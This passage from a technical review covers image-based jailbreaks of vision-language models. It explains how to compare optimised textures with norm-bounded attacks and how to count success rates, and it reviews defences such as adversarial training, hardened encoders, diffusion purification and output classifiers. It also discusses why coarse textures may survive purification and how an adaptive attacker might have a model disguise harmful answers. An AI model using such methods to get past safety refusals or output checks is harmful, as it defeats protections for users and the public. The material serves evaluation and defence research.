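The wording of the request must be identical in every condition, because UltraBreak's results show how much wording can matter. The condition without an image is also necessary. Niu and colleagues presented a harmful answer from LLaVA as evidence that their image transferred, but Schaeffer and colleagues sent the same prompt with no image and got almost the same answer.

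The bounded attack and the optimised texture should get the same number of queries. If only the bounded attack can use gradients, a difference in results may come from that extra access to the model. The comparison is fairest when both searches use only the model's outputs. On an open model, the tester can also run a bounded attack with gradients as a stronger check on whether the norm ball contains a failure.

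The tester should choose the texture settings and optimise the bounded image on one set of requests, then measure ASR on another. The same judge should score every answer without knowing which image came with it, and should separate refusals from irrelevant answers. The tester needs several models to compare rankings.

If the optimised texture works much better than the bounded attack on new requests, the tester should first measure how far the texture is from the reference image. If the texture lies within the norm bound, the bounded search missed a failure there. If it lies outside, the tester should strengthen the bounded search with more starting points and queries. If the stronger search also fails, the weakness is more likely to exist only outside the bound, although this would not prove it.

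If unselected textures cause as many refusal failures as optimised ones, the model is probably vulnerable to the whole family of patterns, and an ordinary user could trigger a failure by accident. If random noise causes just as many, the texture's structure doesn't matter much.

#### Counting the requests that change

Because every condition uses the same requests, the tester can compare the answers in pairs. Suppose the tester sends 100 requests, each once with a blank image and once with a texture. With the texture, 12 answers change from refusal to compliance and four change the other way. The other 84 stay the same, so ASR is eight points higher with the texture.

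McNemar's test asks how surprising this would be if the texture had no effect. In that case, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 going towards compliance is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.038

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads from 16 tosses. Doubling this, to allow for an equally large effect in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.077. An eight-point gain on 100 requests is therefore not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 requests and the same proportions, 24 changes against eight, p would be about 0.007.

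Many gains in this field are smaller than eight points and come from fewer than 200 requests. Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores on many VLMs vary by about ten points from random sampling alone, with no adversarial image. Sending each request several times under each condition would reduce this variation.

#### Counting the attempts

Unequal numbers of attempts can create a much larger false effect. In another invented example, the model has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request, whatever image comes with it. A tester sends each request once with a blank image but tries 16 textures and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

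1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 27.6%

The blank image would have an ASR of about 2% and the textures about 28%, although the textures had no effect.

The size of the error depends on how the 2% is distributed across requests. If two requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, 16 attempts still give an ASR of 2%. A tester can't work out the correction from the average alone, so they have to test the blank image with the same number of attempts as the texture.

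## Do defences against norm-bounded attacks stop textures?

Defences built for norm-bounded attacks only sometimes protect against other changes to an image. Training a model on small pixel perturbations sometimes helps with larger changes, but it can also make the model less accurate on foggy images. Cleaning an image with a diffusion model removes fine noise well but may leave a coarse texture in place. Checking the model's answer instead of the image looks more promising, because the check does not depend on what the image looks like. None of the experiments below measured refusal under an optimised texture, so the evidence is indirect.

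### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model with attacked images. Mądry and colleagues framed it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where the max covers every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the right answer for image x, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice, the program runs a few steps of PGD to find an image inside the box with high loss, adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and repeats.

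Adversarial training searches for worst-case images only within the norm bound, so it lowers the loss only there. Any protection outside the bound is a side effect of what the model learned. The training gave some protection against the Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues, but the strongest recolouring attack tested by Fazlija and colleagues still fooled an adversarially trained classifier on most photographs.

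Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a broader test for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019. The later version adds 18 attacks outside the Lp norms, and the benchmark includes Gabor noise with optimised settings. The team found that the usual robustness measures did not capture how well a classifier withstood attacks it had not been trained on.

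Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm in the min-max problem with a perceptual distance similar to LPIPS. They tested the resulting classifiers on five kinds of attack that the training had not used. When an image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five, their method more than doubled the accuracy of the next best model. This is good evidence that training on a wider set of perturbations protects against more kinds of attack. But the method still limits perturbations to a perceptual budget, and a photograph redrawn in charcoal would probably exceed it.

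### Hardened encoders for VLMs

Adversarially training a whole VLM is expensive, so researchers have mostly hardened the vision encoder alone. Robust CLIP, a 2024 method also known as FARE, fine-tunes CLIP's encoder so that perturbed images produce nearly the same vectors as clean ones did originally. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, training minimises

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖², over every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

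A developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model, because the encoder's vectors stay close to CLIP's. Sim-CLIP, from the same year, also keeps its vectors close to CLIP's.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They trained LLaVA with larger encoders that had already been adversarially trained on web-scale data. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used encoders adversarially trained only to match images with text, then adversarially trained the projection and language model as well.

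The table gives the 2026 study's results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. The attack has an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and uses the defended model's gradients, so it is adapted to each defence. Caption scores measure how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

| Encoder | Questions right, unaltered | Questions right, attacked | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
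| CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 48.5% | 14.2% | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 13.1% | 85.6 | 11.2 |
| Largest *Robust-LLaVA* encoder | 45.8% | 22.4% | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| 2026 encoder | 51.9% | 25.9% | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| 2026 encoder, language model also trained | 49.4% | 30.2% | 92.1 | 43.5 |

The newest models are much more robust than Robust CLIP and lose less accuracy on unaltered images, but the attack still makes the best of them get about two-fifths of its correct answers wrong. Hardening the encoder first was essential. When Malik, Naseer and Khan adversarially trained a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under attack was still zero.

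The largest loss in accuracy is in reading text, and average scores obscure it. In the *Robust-LLaVA* tests, LLaVA answered 44% of questions about text in images correctly with CLIP, 33% with Robust CLIP and 24% with the largest new encoder. Adding a CLIP encoder alongside the new one raised the score to 46%, but the attacker could then attack the model through CLIP. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the caption score on one set of photographs fell from 93 to 18.

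### Fog, contrast and other changes outside the bound

*Robust-LLaVA* also tested ordinary image corruptions, such as bad weather and blur, at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of its caption score each model lost between the mildest level and the most severe.

| Corruption | CLIP | Robust CLIP | Sim-CLIP | *Robust-LLaVA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 82% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
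| Snow | 14% | 50% | 48% | 25% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 49% | 28% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 7% | 2% |

The fog is a procedural texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who designed these corruptions, generate it with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces random cloud-like patterns. All three hardened encoders performed far worse than plain CLIP on fog, but slightly better on JPEG compression, which mostly alters fine detail. One plausible explanation is that training against tiny pixel changes makes an encoder depend more on large differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast reduce.

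This result is strong evidence against assuming that a norm-bounded defence will also work against textures. But the evidence is limited because nobody optimised the fog to fool the models, and the result shows worse captions rather than failures to refuse.

Two other studies support this conclusion. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation (outlining the objects in an image) and question answering under natural variation in images. Robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases. Yao and colleagues' attack, which set no bound on the final image, also beat a norm-bounded attack on a BLIP-2 model with a hardened encoder.

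### Hardened encoders and harmful answers

Captions are weak evidence about safety, but *Robust-LLaVA* reports two tests that measure it more directly. One used the attack by Qi and colleagues with a budget of 128/255, about half the full pixel range, and counted toxic answers to 1,200 prompts. The other used HADES, a black-box attack with no norm bound that moves harmful words into the image as text and adds a generated picture of harmful content. This test used 600 harmful instructions, and an automatic judge assessed the answers.

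| Encoder | Toxic answers, bounded attack | ASR, HADES | Questions about text right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 503 | 62% | 44% |
| Robust CLIP | 299 | 56% | 33% |
| Sim-CLIP | 422 | 56% | 25% |
| *Robust-LLaVA*, largest | 137 | 48% | 24% |
| *Robust-LLaVA*, second largest | 272 | 45% | 25% |

Hardening reduced harmful answers in both tests. The reduction was modest with HADES, where the best model still gave a harmful answer to almost half of the instructions. The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the comparison includes no count for unaltered images, so an encoder that leads to fewer toxic answers in general would look more robust than it is.

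The HADES gains could also come partly from poor reading, since a model that can't read the words in the picture can't follow them. But poor reading doesn't explain all of the gains, because Sim-CLIP reads text about as badly as the two *Robust-LLaVA* encoders, yet its attack success rate is 8 to 10 points higher. Counting refusals separately from off-topic replies would help to settle the question, but neither test did this.

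Malik, Naseer and Khan also report fewer toxic answers from their 2026 models under white-box image attacks, although they didn't train the models specifically against jailbreaks. These attacks also perturbed images within a budget. Both studies measure the downside of hardening as lost accuracy, so they don't show whether hardening makes a model refuse more harmless requests.

### Purification

Another kind of defence cleans the image before the VLM receives it. DiffPure, which was developed for classifiers, adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The added noise is meant to obscure the attacker's perturbation so that the diffusion model removes both.

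Wang and colleagues found that a small number of diffusion steps doesn't completely remove the perturbation. They subtracted the clean image from the purified one, and after 50 to 150 steps the difference often looked much like Gaussian noise. They judged this partly by kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and they counted values between 3 and 6 as close to Gaussian.

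They therefore combined purification with their noise-augmented safety training, which had already taught the VLMs to handle such noise, and called the result DiffPure-VLM. The table shows the share of prompts that drew toxic answers from safety-trained models at an attack budget of 32/255.

| Safety-trained model | Clean image | Attacked | Purified, 50 steps | Purified, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
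| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 11.9% |

Neither safety training nor purification stopped the attack on its own. On MiniGPT-4 without safety training, purification lowered the toxicity rate from 59.4% to 45.5%, about what plain Gaussian noise produced (44.1%) and well above the 34.8% for clean images. Using both brought toxicity back to roughly the clean-image level. Stronger attacks required more purification steps. At 64/255, 50 steps were not enough for InternVL2 or MiniGPT-4, and Wang and colleagues recommend 100.

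These are strong results against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Wang and colleagues don't describe an attack that took it into account, for example by averaging over many purified versions of the image. The safety training lowered the three models' scores on a test of general ability by at most 3.7 points. Those scores don't include the effect of purification, which shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels and could make small text unreadable.

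#### Why a texture might survive

Purification depends on the added noise being strong enough to hide the perturbation. A coarse pattern is much harder to hide than a fine one. At step t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and āₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. With the standard schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise after 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, relative to the image.

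If an attacker changes one pixel by 16 levels, the change is only about 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, so the diffusion model has little chance of detecting it. If the attacker instead makes a band in a texture 16 levels brighter, averaging over a 16-by-16 block of pixels inside the band reduces the noise by a factor of 16, to about 2.7 levels, so the band stands out by about six standard deviations.

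A diffusion model could therefore still detect the band clearly after 100 steps. It tends to restore whatever looks like a normal part of a picture, such as folds in cloth or veins in marble, but it could still remove a pattern that looks out of place. The calculation shows that coarseness matters as well as budget, since the band stays within 16/255.

More steps would hide coarser patterns, but they would also destroy the picture. Wang and colleagues found that the image content changed considerably after 500 steps and was substantially different after 750. They tested only PGD perturbations and Gaussian noise, so their results don't show whether purification could hide a Perlin pattern or the texture of a charcoal drawing without destroying the picture. A tester could find out by purifying textured images and measuring how much of the texture remains and how often the VLM refuses.

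#### Adding noise without removing it

A simpler defence adds random noise to each image and sends it straight to the VLM. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried this on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which norm-bounded attacks otherwise defeat almost completely. The noise raised the model's performance under attack to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on clean images.

In their measurements, noise moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean images, and mostly back towards the vectors of the clean originals. The cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. This suggests that the attack had found an unusual combination of pixel values that small random changes could spoil.

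The defence also held against an attacker who knew about the noise and optimised the image over many noisy copies, but it failed against a fully adaptive white-box attacker. The tests used captions and questions, not harmful requests. A texture might withstand noise better than these perturbations did, especially if the attacker optimised it to work under many views and lighting conditions, but this is a guess.

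### Checking the answer

A classifier that examines only the VLM's answer doesn't have to recognise the attack, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever image led to it. A texture can affect the classifier only by changing what the VLM writes. This is a clear advantage over filters that inspect images. In the hidden-text benchmark by Li and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 missed nearly every threat spelled out in scenery.

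In their ICML 2026 study of four attacks that convey a harmful request through pictures instead of stating it openly, Azulay and colleagues tested a small public classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B. They ran it on answers to the attack that encodes the request in visual symbols. With five tries per request, that attack had succeeded 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 40.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.2% on GPT-5.2. The classifier flagged most of the answers that complied and rarely flagged refusals. Some of the answers it missed may have been harmless but mislabelled by the study's judges.

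The paper presents output classifiers as a defence that works even when an attack has bypassed the image filters. This experiment gives that claim limited support. It shows that the classifier can catch answers that the attack has already produced, but the experiment covers only one of the four attacks and doesn't compare the classifier with an image filter.

It also doesn't show how often the classifier would block useful answers. A refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a chemistry lesson or a description of a crime novel is harder. Even a small rate of wrongly blocked answers matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would block 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked answers would be harmless.

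Studies of text-only models give better evidence of how much defences increase refusals and computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers added classifiers for prompts and answers to a language model. Their improved version increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier version, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. These attackers could adapt to the defence, unlike those in the test by Azulay and colleagues.

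An adaptive attacker would try to make the VLM disguise its answer, for instance by writing it in code. The VLM would then have to follow the instructions for the disguise as well as stop refusing. Those instructions would probably have to be in the request, since a texture with a few settings gives the attacker very little control over the wording of an answer.
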